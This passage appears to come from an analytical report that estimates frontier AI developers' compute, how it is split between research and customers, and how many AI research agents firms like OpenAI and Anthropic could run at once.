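Dean's forecasts for individual companies were less accurate than his world total. He expected Google to add 2.2 million H100e in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about 3.6 million. For Meta he expected 1.6 million, compared with about 1.5 million, and for xAI 1.3 million, compared with about 0.4 million. His xAI forecast relied on an announcement that the company would spend around $30 billion on servers that year, so the error came mainly from assuming that xAI would carry out its spending plan.

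### Where DeepMind's uncertainty comes from

Tests like these can identify unreliable steps, but not how much each step contributes to the uncertainty in the final estimate. Epoch AI's published ranges make that calculation possible for DeepMind. The estimate multiplies the number of chips Google owned by the share that were running and by DeepMind's share of those running chips.

The inputs are multiplied, so their uncertainties are easier to combine as logarithms. One can measure each input's uncertainty by dividing the upper end of its 90% interval by the lower end and taking the natural logarithm. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, an input's share of the variance is the square of this logarithm divided by the sum of the squares for all the inputs.

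| Input | 90% interval | Upper ÷ lower | Logarithm | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 4.25–5.85 million H100e | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 12% |
| Share running | 55–88% | 1.60 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 25% |
| DeepMind's share | 32–67% | 2.09 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Combined | | 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

The combined ratio matches Epoch AI's published interval for DeepMind, 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e. Multiplying the three ratios would give 4.6, which would be right only if all three errors always went in the same direction.

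A perfect count of Google's chips would reduce the ratio only from 2.5 to 2.4, whereas it would fall to about 1.8 if Google disclosed DeepMind's exact share. Analysts can therefore do little to improve this estimate by studying suppliers' accounts.

In the same calculation for the chips Meta owns, the share used by its laboratory accounts for 71% of the variance. For Anthropic, total power accounts for about 81%, and the efficiency of its chips for the rest. These percentages depend on the ranges Epoch AI chose. If its range for installation times was too narrow, for example, the share of chips running accounts for more of the variance than the table shows.

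### Errors that estimates share

Two estimates that agree are strong evidence only if they could have been wrong in different ways. Dean and Epoch AI both estimated that xAI had about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2024, but both relied on the company's public statements about the same site. Dean also took his trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and checked his figures for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft against an earlier Epoch AI report.

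Epoch AI's datasets depend on one another too. Its ownership estimates build on its model of Nvidia's sales, and it uses them in turn to infer which chips are in many data centers. If the sales model is too low by as much as Huang's figures suggest, correcting it would raise Nvidia's total by about 8%. The estimate of Meta's Nvidia chips would rise from 1.84 million to about 2 million H100e if it grew in proportion, and the estimates for Microsoft and Amazon would rise too. Because all three rely on the same sales model, agreement among them would not have revealed the error.

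The same error has a smaller effect on the estimate for OpenAI, because Epoch AI uses Nvidia's sales only to estimate OpenAI's mix of chips. Nvidia's figures imply four Hoppers for every three Blackwells, compared with about five for every three in the model. Assuming the usual power per chip, correcting the mix adds about 3% to the compute each megawatt supports.

Shared errors also matter when analysts add up many sites. If each of ten equally large sites has a power estimate that is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the total should be within a factor of about 1.11 equally often. If half of the variance comes from an error that all ten estimates share, the factor is about 1.28, and adding more sites hardly improves it. Epoch AI's allowance for equipment around the servers is a likely source of shared error, because it is the same percentage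 for every type of chip.

SemiAnalysis is another shared source. Epoch AI relies on it for chip prices, rental prices and hyperscalers' discounts, and for evidence of how much compute Google and Meta give their laboratories. If SemiAnalysis overestimated both laboratories' shares, Epoch AI's estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs could both be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

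The figure for OpenAI's power capacity came from the company and the figure for its cloud bill came from press reports, so the two are better to compare, though not fully independent. The count of about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana is a more independent check on Epoch AI's power estimate for the first seven buildings, because the count came from the head of Amazon's cloud business, while Epoch AI had dated the buildings from their roofs.

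## How much of the compute goes to research

The estimates so far cover all the compute a developer can use. Some of it serves customers, and the rest is research compute, used for experiments, training and running the AI systems that help the developer's own researchers. Analysts can mean four different things when they ask how intensively a developer does research.

| Meaning | What outsiders can learn about it |
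|---|---|
| Research compute in total | Rough estimates, from total compute and reports of how spending was divided |
| Research compute as a share of all compute | Shares of spending for a year or half-year, from accounts and leaked documents |
| Research compute per researcher | Very little, because developers seldom publish how many researchers they have |
| The part of research done by AI | Only what developers say themselves, mostly about code |

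A developer's spending on research compute and research's share of its total compute spending can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, while research's share of its compute spending fell from roughly three-quarters to half. An analyst who looked only at the share might think OpenAI had cut back on research.

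### OpenAI's spending in 2024 and 2025

The most detailed breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, which is based on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The research figure was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into one total of $5 billion, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separated the two.

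Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the final training runs, the ones that produced the models OpenAI released. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Combining all the low values and then all the high values gives:

- 40,000 × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 = $130 million
- 100,000 × 165 days × 24 hours × $3 = $1.19 billion

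For other models, it started from the number of operations. It estimated that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips ran at a quarter of their rated 16-bit speed and cost $2 an hour, that training run would have cost between $22 million and $112 million. The table shows the resulting breakdown.

| Use of compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
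| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The $4.5 billion is a remainder, so it includes small test runs, the generation of artificial training data, and models that OpenAI trained but never released. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts. Still, even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.19 billion, that would be less than a quarter of the research budget, so experiments and other work almost certainly took most of it.

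The pattern is similar at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose listing documents Denain and Wu (2026) used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

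These are shares of money, and experiments probably get fewer calculations per dollar than final runs do, because researchers' chips stand idle between runs and jobs fail or need debugging. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of the money, but they would account for 17.5% of the calculations if its experiments used their chips half as efficiently.

Epoch AI estimates that research and development took half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or about $8 billion. Applying that share to the chips OpenAI had at the end of the year gives about 900,000 H100e. This assumes that research and inference used equally expensive chips and that the December split matched the year's average.

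The estimate of 900,000 H100e for research could be too low. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. If all of that payment was for compute, research accounted for about 65% of the reported $16.3 billion compute bill, which would correspond to 1.13 million H100e.

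It could also be too high, because the research share fell from an average of about 74% in 2024 to about 50% in 2025. If it fell steadily, it was about 37% by December 2025, or 640,000 H100e. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these figures.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus provides better information about 2026, though it doesn't state the split directly. Tom's Hardware estimated the split by subtracting the cost of serving customers from the total compute bill.

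| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last row includes all of Anthropic's own use of Claude. The accounts don't separate use that belongs in research compute, such as running experiments, from use that doesn't, such as helping the legal department.

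The share of compute going to research rose at Anthropic while it fell at OpenAI. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it must have turned some business away, and its spending on customers depended partly on how many chips it chose to give them. The rise in its research share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its customers wanted less.

Applying 66% to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic at the end of 2025 gives about 790,000 for research and internal use. That is close to the 900,000 for OpenAI, which had almost 50% more compute in total. The comparison is rough because the 66% is for the following six months and includes all internal use.

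Spending became a worse guide to the number of chips in use later in 2026. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, including $5 billion for expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. At the prices assumed earlier, that $5 billion paid for about 0.5 million of the 2.0 million H100e that Anthropic was using, or half of third-quarter compute spending for about 25% of the compute. If those chips served only customers, spending would overstate the share of compute used to serve customers.

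Anthropic's staff numbers allow only a loose estimate of compute per researcher. It had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At the rate of the first half, its research and internal compute cost at least $11.9 billion a year, or $2.2 million per employee. That would be $4.5 million per researcher if half of the employees were researchers, and $9 million if a quarter were. Meta has promised the most compute per researcher in the industry, but the promise is too vague to estimate from.

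### Alphabet's and SpaceX's accounts

Alphabet reports a category of expenses called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. The company says these are mainly for shared AI research and development, but they also cover salaries, philanthropy, and some finance, personnel and legal costs, including certain fines. The total may leave out research that Alphabet's product divisions pay for.

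Epoch AI estimates that the AI research in this category was costing $15 to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. It also estimates that Google's own chips cost DeepMind less than $1 per H100e-hour, because Google pays no cloud company's profit margin. If half of the money went to compute at $1 an hour, the calculation would be:

- $7.5 billion ÷ $8,760 per H100e-year = 860,000 H100e
- $10 billion ÷ $8,760 per H100e-year = 1.14 million H100e

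Epoch AI thinks such results may be too high. Its middle values give DeepMind about 975,000 H100e outside Google Cloud, and some of those were running Gemini for consumers. The estimates also rest on a guess about the share of the money that went to compute. If that share was a quarter, they would be half as large. Alphabet's figure is therefore good evidence that DeepMind's research budget was similar to OpenAI's, but weak evidence about how many chips DeepMind used for research.

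SpaceX's prospectus separates research from the cost of serving users, but only for some expenses. In 2025 its "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs rose by $1.44 billion for research and by $412 million for serving, so research accounted for 78% of the increase. SpaceX did not give the 2024 level, so research's share of the total can't be calculated and could be quite different. These costs include networks and buildings, and cover the social network X as well as the AI laboratory. GPU depreciation, which rose by another $1.67 billion, is a separate item that Epoch AI does not divide between research and serving.

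### Why buildings don't show the split

Satellite images and permits don't show how a developer divides its compute between research and customers. A developer can use the same chips to serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, when demand is lower, without changing the building, its substation or its cooling system. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and moves it to wherever it expects the most benefit.

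Internal agents make it even harder to separate research from serving customers. When an agent writes code for one of Anthropic's researchers, it may run the same model on the same kind of chip as an agent that writes code for a customer. Seeing what type of calculation each chip was doing would not be enough to tell the two uses apart. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and then trains it on the results. Most of that work is inference, and so is generating artificial training data. Counting all inference as serving customers would therefore underestimate research compute.

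A company's stated purpose for a site is better evidence, but it describes a plan. Meta said it would use its cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. The others may have run experiments, trained smaller models or done something else.

### GPT-5 and the training pauses

OpenAI's total compute is a poor guide to how much it uses to train a model. The power capacity of its data centers more than tripled in 2025, yet Epoch AI judged that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for the earlier GPT-4.5.

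Epoch AI cited a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thought GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. It also expected the next flagship model's final training run to be larger again, once OpenAI had learned how to scale up post-training (the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text).

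The size of a final run is a poor guide to total research compute, and vice versa. If final runs use a tenth of research compute, a developer could double the compute for them and increase the total by only 10%. Outsiders could easily miss a change that small because their estimates are so uncertain.

In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training while its data centers remained in place. This was a good test of whether outside data could reveal a change in research activity, and the pause did not show up in any of the public data described so far.

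Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers end on December 31, 2025. Newer estimates would not have helped, because Epoch AI counts every chip a developer has available, including idle chips. Its data center database records capacity, not use, and its figure for Abilene stayed the same throughout both months. Oracle's September announcement made the site appear to be growing.

Spending data would probably have missed the pauses too. OpenAI's accounts for those months are not public, and a company that rents chips on long contracts normally pays for them whether it uses them or not. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand".

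Thermal images come closest to measuring use, but SynMax's August image was of Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. To detect a pause, an analyst would need images from before and during it, at a site known to be training OpenAI's models. Even then, the buildings would have stayed warm if OpenAI had used the spare chips to serve customers. Outsiders knew about the pauses because OpenAI announced them.

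### Does compute limit the pace of research?

Estimates of research compute are most useful if the number of experiments a developer can run determines how fast it progresses. If AI systems can instead speed up research by doing more of the researchers' work, a developer could progress faster with the same chips, and the change would not show up in outside estimates of its compute.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic appears to be staking its business on such gains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic claims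 it would otherwise lose to rivals.

But code is only one input to research, and writing more of it doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. Suppose a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The project then runs 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times as fast. The table shows the result for *s* = 45, which is a generous reading of Anthropic's figure.

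| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times |

The disagreement is largely about the first column and whether AI labor can shrink it. OpenAI's 2024 spending supports the view that compute is the limit, because the company put about nine-tenths of its research compute into work other than final training runs. That would have been wasteful if its researchers could have found the best methods without so many large experiments. Denain and Wu argue that frontier companies face many plausible directions and have to spend heavily to learn which ones work at scale.

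Anthropic's growth is also consistent with this view. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by 329% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while its staff grew by about 170% in the year to September. If labor could easily have replaced compute, Anthropic would have had less reason to expand its compute so much faster than its staff. However, part of the new compute served customers, and part ran Claude in place of additional staff.

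The main counterargument is that the amount of compute a project needs isn't fixed. Better researchers, human or AI, can choose more informative experiments, test ideas on smaller models and catch mistakes before a long run begins. The idle time that Denain and Wu describe leaves room for improvement. If AI agents halved the compute needed for each result, a project that had spent half its time waiting would go 3.8 times as fast instead of 2.0 times, with no change in the developer's H100e.

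Companies that follow the leaders offer some evidence that knowledge can replace experiments. They can read published research, imitate what works and train on the outputs of better models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute for final runs than OpenAI did, as would be expected if knowledge replaced experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. A leader also has nobody to copy, so its AI agents would have to discover what followers can learn from others.

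OpenAI trained its new flagship, GPT-5, with a smaller final training run, which suggests that better methods can replace some training compute. But OpenAI was also spending more on research compute than the year before, so those methods may have come from running more experiments.

Epoch AI takes a position between the two. It calls growing compute the key physical trend behind frontier progress, but sees no reason to expect progress to stop if that growth slows, because companies can keep doing research on a fixed amount of compute. The evidence suggests that compute limits progress at least partly. Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code is the largest measured gain from AI labor cited here, but the company's compute also grew several-fold over the same period, so we can't tell what AI labor would have achieved without that growth.

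AI labor also uses compute, because agents run on the same chips as experiments. A developer that gives more chips to agents has fewer left to test the agents' ideas, unless it diverts chips from serving customers. Anthropic's $5.93 billion covered both experiments and agents, and its accounts don't show how much went to each.

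## How many AI research agents a developer could run at once

From an estimate of a developer's chips, we can calculate the largest number of AI agents it could run at once:

- Agents = H100e assigned to agents × tokens per second per H100e ÷ tokens per second per agent

Models write one token, or word fragment, at a time. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so an agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces almost 40 words per second.

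In theory, we can calculate a chip's throughput (the tokens it produces per second) from its speed at arithmetic. For each token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and these are called active parameters. The open model Kimi K2.6, for example, has 1 trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones. The formula is:

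- Tokens per second per H100e = utilization × rated speed ÷ (2 × active parameters)

The table gives the inputs for an example based on OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute assigned to agents | 87,000 H100e | Assumed to be 5% of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI |
| Rated speed of one H100e | 1,979 trillion operations per second | Nvidia's specification |
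| Active parameters | 100 billion | Assumed, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the number |
| Utilization | 10% | Assumed |
| Speed per agent | 50 tokens per second | Assumed, but similar to commercial services |

At these values, the calculation is:

- 10% × 1,979 trillion ÷ (2 × 100 billion) = 990 tokens per second per H100e
- 87,000 × 990 ÷ 50 = 1.7 million agents

Four of the five inputs are assumptions, and each could be far off. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and that chips running such models reach 5 to 30% utilization. The next table uses those ranges and changes one input at a time.

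| Input | Range | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's compute | 1% to 20% | 0.34 to 6.9 million |
| Active parameters | 300 billion to 50 billion | 0.57 to 3.4 million |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | 0.86 to 5.2 million |
| Tokens per second per agent | 100 to 30 | 0.86 to 2.9 million |

OpenAI could run 29,000 agents if all four inputs were at their worst values and 69 million if all were at their best. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, and treating each range as an independent 90% interval gives a combined interval of about 180,000 to 11 million. More than half of the variance comes from the share of compute assigned to agents, which OpenAI can change at will. Uncertainty about OpenAI's total compute matters much less. Across Epoch AI's interval for it, the result ranges only from 1.2 million to 2.2 million agents.

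### Reading and remembering

The arithmetic formula counts only the tokens an agent writes, but an agent also reads its instructions, files and the output of its tools. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models reading and writing separately. A chip can read many tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it reads. If an agent reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the model processes 26 tokens for each one it writes. Reading also takes more operations per token as the text gets longer, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

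Memory is usually the limit when a model generates text. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and its KV cache, which stores information about the text so far. Agents running on the same chips can share one fetch of the parameters, but each has its own cache.

Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s show how much this matters. The parameters take up 0.5 terabytes, and an agent with 128,000 tokens of context (the text it has to keep in view) needs a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes. The rack can in theory fetch 576 terabytes per second, but Epoch AI finds that systems achieve about 30% of that. For agents writing 50 tokens per second, the calculation is:

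- 576 TB per second × 30% ÷ 50 = 3.46 TB fetched for each round of tokens
- (3.46 TB − 0.5 TB) ÷ 4.5 GB = about 660 agents per rack

This works out to about 180 tokens per second per H100e, whereas the arithmetic formula with 10% utilization gives 3,100 for the same model. Developers can recover some of the difference with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them at once. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple the speed of text generation when memory bandwidth is the limit.

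Memory can also run out. The same rack has 13.4 terabytes, enough for the model and about 2,900 caches of that size. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system whose memory is full may be using little of its arithmetic speed or bandwidth, because it has no room for the additional agents that would use the rest. The chip speed listed on a data sheet would not reveal this problem.

### Throughput in 2026

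Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. It then estimated how many tokens per second all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they all ran K2.6. The table converts these estimates to H100e, at 2.53 H100e per chip, and applies them to the 87,000 H100e in the example.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Worldwide tokens per second | Tokens per second per H100e | Utilization, counting only written tokens | Agents on 87,000 H100e |
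|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2,300 | 7.5% | 4.0 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 700 | 2.3% | 1.2 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 58 | 0.2% | 100,000 |

The agent counts are slightly too high, because Epoch AI required a speed of only 35 tokens per second per user, while the table assumes 50.

The middle row is closest to a typical request from a coding agent. Its total of 1.2 million agents is close to the original 1.7 million only because K2.6 has a third as many active parameters as the example assumed. A model with 100 billion active parameters, running at 2.3% utilization, would support about 390,000 agents.

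The best closed models may also cost much more to run than K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, its leading model in spring 2026. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit margin, while K2.6 sold at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost about 3.75 times as much per token to run, and the 1.2 million agents in the middle row would fall to about 320,000.

Epoch AI's figures may also be too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the model reads the whole input from scratch for every request. Each request from an agent mostly repeats the previous one, so chips can reuse the cache for the repeated text. SemiAnalysis finds that the reused share of the input approaches 100% as a session goes on. This matters most in the last row, where reading 128,000 tokens takes up much of the time.

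A newer benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), measures the number of agents directly and allows this reuse. It replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. The sessions run for up to 200 turns, and the average request has about 27,000 tokens of input. The test adds agents until fewer than three-quarters of requests meet the target writing speed or fewer than 95% start producing an answer within a set time.

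Nvidia reports results for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at a target of 30 tokens per second. Each GB300 could run 57.5 agents, and each H200 could run 1.4. The 87,000 H100e in the example could therefore run 2.0 million agents if they were all GB300s, or 122,000 if all H200s. With three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, roughly OpenAI's estimated mix at the end of 2025, they could run about 1.3 million, almost all of them on the Blackwells.

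Those results put the GB300 about 41 times ahead of the H200, compared with eight times in Epoch AI's rating of their potential for serving agents. Software probably explains part of the difference, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and says they may have more room for improvement. Even so, H100e is clearly a poor unit for counting agents, since it treats a GB300 as equal to only 2.53 H200s.

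The benchmark's agents-per-megawatt results also can't be applied directly to a data center's IT power, because they count only the power drawn by the GPUs and their memory. Nvidia gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300. Including the servers and surrounding equipment, a GB300 needs about 2,200 watts, so a megawatt of IT power supports about 26,000 agents, less than half Nvidia's figure.

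Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* also defines "total server throughput" to include tokens read, even those from the cache. If an agent reads 27,000 tokens and writes 500, this measure is 55 times the number of tokens written. Dividing it by a writing speed of 50 tokens per second per agent would overestimate the number of agents by the same factor.

### Published calculations

The compute forecast for AI 2027 includes the best-known estimate of research agents at a single developer. Dean assumed that the leading company would use 6% of its compute to run them throughout 2027. In the first quarter, that would be 400,000 H100e, enough for 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. In the fourth, it would be 1 million H100e, enough for 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. (The forecast's summary rounds this up to about 1 million copies.)

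Dean calculated these numbers from memory capacity and bandwidth, assuming that the company had designed its own chips for inference. Under the arithmetic formula, his first-quarter estimate is probably too high for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Each H100e would have to produce 172 tokens per second, which requires 174% of its rated 8-bit speed. Dean assumed 4-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a Blackwell's speed, but even then the chips would need 87% utilization, and Epoch AI's benchmark data suggest that 65% is realistic when arithmetic is the limit. The fourth-quarter estimate needs only 26% utilization in 4-bit arithmetic, because he expected the model to have shrunk to 2 trillion parameters.

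Denain and colleagues asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with all its inference chips, which they put at 480,000 H100e in autumn 2025. They estimated OpenAI's output in two ways, from its chips and from the number of ChatGPT messages, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day. To convert tokens into workers, they again used two methods:

- A person who thinks 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers.
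- GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million per workday, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The combined estimate was 7 million workdays of output per day, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that the AI can do. This is not the number of agents running at once. At 50 tokens per second each, 4.4 million agents running around the clock would produce the same 19 trillion tokens a day.

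The table puts these estimates in the same unit, assuming that total throughput would stay the same if each agent ran at 50 tokens per second.

| Estimate | H100e | Tokens per second per H100e | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for OpenAI, end of 2025 | 87,000 | 990 | 1.7 million |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | 480,000 | 460 | 4.4 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 400,000 | 172 | 1.4 million |
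| Dean, late 2027 | 1 million | 258 | 5.2 million |

The example has the highest throughput per H100e, so the other calculations are another reason to treat its 1.7 million as optimistic.

A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* in October 2026, is that the AI chip memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. OpenAI had roughly a tenth of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If it had the same share of this memory and used 5% of it for research agents, it could run 165,000 to 855,000 of them using frontier models. That is fewer than in the example, even though the world will have far more chips by the end of 2027.

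In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) projected hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. He counted AI systems with traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, that might make people consider them worthy of moral concern. If one model on one group of chips provided a hundred people with virtual friends, he would count a hundred minds. Many of them could be idle at any given moment, so his totals can't be compared directly with a number of agents running at once. Shiller also expected demand, not compute, to be the main limit, but compute may be the main limit on research agents inside a developer that is short of chips.

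Earlier estimates were similarly large. *Counting AGIs* cites one calculation that the developer of GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each writing 10 words per second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the chips used to train a future model could run "millions of instances" of it by about 2027.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, a rare disclosure of actual use.

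Anthropic was using very roughly 2.0 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Under the example's assumptions, 5% of that could run at most 2.0 million agents, about 66 times the reported 30,000. Under the same assumptions, 30,000 agents would need 1,500 H100e, less than 0.1% of the total.

The gap may be much smaller in practice. At the throughput in the table for 128,000 tokens of input, 30,000 agents would need about 26,000 H100e. If Anthropic's model also needed 3.75 times as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6, the agents would need 97,000 H100e, or almost 5% of Anthropic's compute. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that agents reread everything for each request, but it shows that we can't infer from the number of agents alone that Anthropic used few chips for them.

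Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents covers only one platform, so agents on its other platforms would add to the total. SemiAnalysis notes that agent sessions launch bursts of short-lived sub-agents, each with its own context. If Anthropic counted a session and its sub-agents as one agent, the 30,000 could be using as many chips as a much larger number of agents without sub-agents. But an agent requires very little computation while it waits for a program to finish, so some of the 30,000 may have been using almost none.

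Anthropic's staff may be another limit, because someone has to choose the agents' tasks and check at least some of the results. The company had about 5,300 employees that month, including those who don't do research. With 30,000 agents, there would be almost six per employee. With 2.0 million, there would be about 380 per employee, which would make choosing tasks and checking results harder.

Anthropic also needed its chips for customers and experiments, so it had little reason to fill 5% of them with agents if the last few thousand agents were less useful than running another experiment or serving another paying customer. The 30,000 figure is therefore evidence of how many agents Anthropic found worth running on that platform, not of how many its chips could support.

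### Agents and their experiments

Research agents also need chips to test their ideas. If each agent uses *c* H100e to run and *e* H100e for experiments, a developer with *R* H100e for research can support *R* ÷ (*c* + *e*) agents. At the example's throughput, *c* is only 0.05, but it is 0.86 in Epoch AI's case with 128,000 tokens of input.

The next table assumes that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025 and used all of them for agents and their experiments, leaving none for the final training of new models.

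| H100e for each agent's experiments | Agents, at 990 tokens per second per H100e | Agents, at 58 tokens per second per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 million | 1.0 million |
| 1 | 860,000 | 480,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 83,000 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 8,900 |

If agents run no experiments, a 17-fold difference in throughput leads to a 17-fold difference in the number of agents a developer could run. If each agent needs 10 H100e for experiments, the same difference in throughput changes the number of agents by less than 10%. For agents that do a lot of experiments, the estimate therefore depends more on how much compute each agent needs for them than on the model's size or the chips' utilization. Outsiders have almost no data on how much compute agents need for experiments.

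Dean forecast that the leading company would use 14% of its compute for experiments in early 2027 and 35% by the end of the year, while using 6% to run agents throughout. That is about 3.3 H100e for experiments per agent in early 2027 and 8.8 by the end of the year. He kept the agents' share at 6% because he thought that with more agents the company would have plenty of research labor but too few chips to test its ideas. At 8.8 H100e per agent, OpenAI's 900,000 H100e would support roughly 100,000 agents.

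The original example looks unrealistic by this measure. Running 1.7 million agents on 87,000 of the 900,000 H100e would leave less than half an H100e per agent for experiments. An agent that used eight H100s for one day would use up 17 days of its share. Some research, such as proving theorems or finding bugs in code, needs few experiments, so a developer could run far more agents on it.

Research output also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of agents. Copies of one model that start from the same information are likely to have similar ideas, so many could end up working on the same approach. In July 2026 Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argued that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress might be limited by how well a company can divide their work, coordinate it and recombine the results. If output grew with the square root of the number of agents, for instance, going from 30,000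 agents to 1.7 million, a 57-fold increase, would multiply output by only 7.5.

Denain and colleagues note that digital workers could share what they learn, which would let them accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do. A company could also have its AI agents search a shared record of earlier experiments before starting new ones. This would reduce duplication but use some of the throughput that the agents need for their own work.

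### Fewer, faster agents

A developer can also use its chips to run fewer agents at higher speed. According to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, lower cost per token lets more agents run on the same hardware, while lower latency lets each agent reason and use tools faster.

In Dean's calculation, making each agent 30 times faster cuts the number of agents by a factor of 440. He considered 1,000 of the specialized chips he expected in 2027, equal to 100,000 H100e, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If the company put one copy of the model on each chip and shared it among 440 agents, it could run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens per second. If it spread each copy over 10 chips and shared it among only 10 agents, it could run 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens per second.

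Each agent would be 30 times as fast, but the company would have only 1/440 as many. Total throughput would fall from 19.8 million to 1.35 million tokens per second, because far fewer agents would share each fetch of the parameters. Dividing the formula's result for 50 tokens per second by 27 would therefore overestimate the number of agents at 1,350 tokens per second. For Dean's chips, it would give about 15,000 agents, 15 times as many as he calculated.

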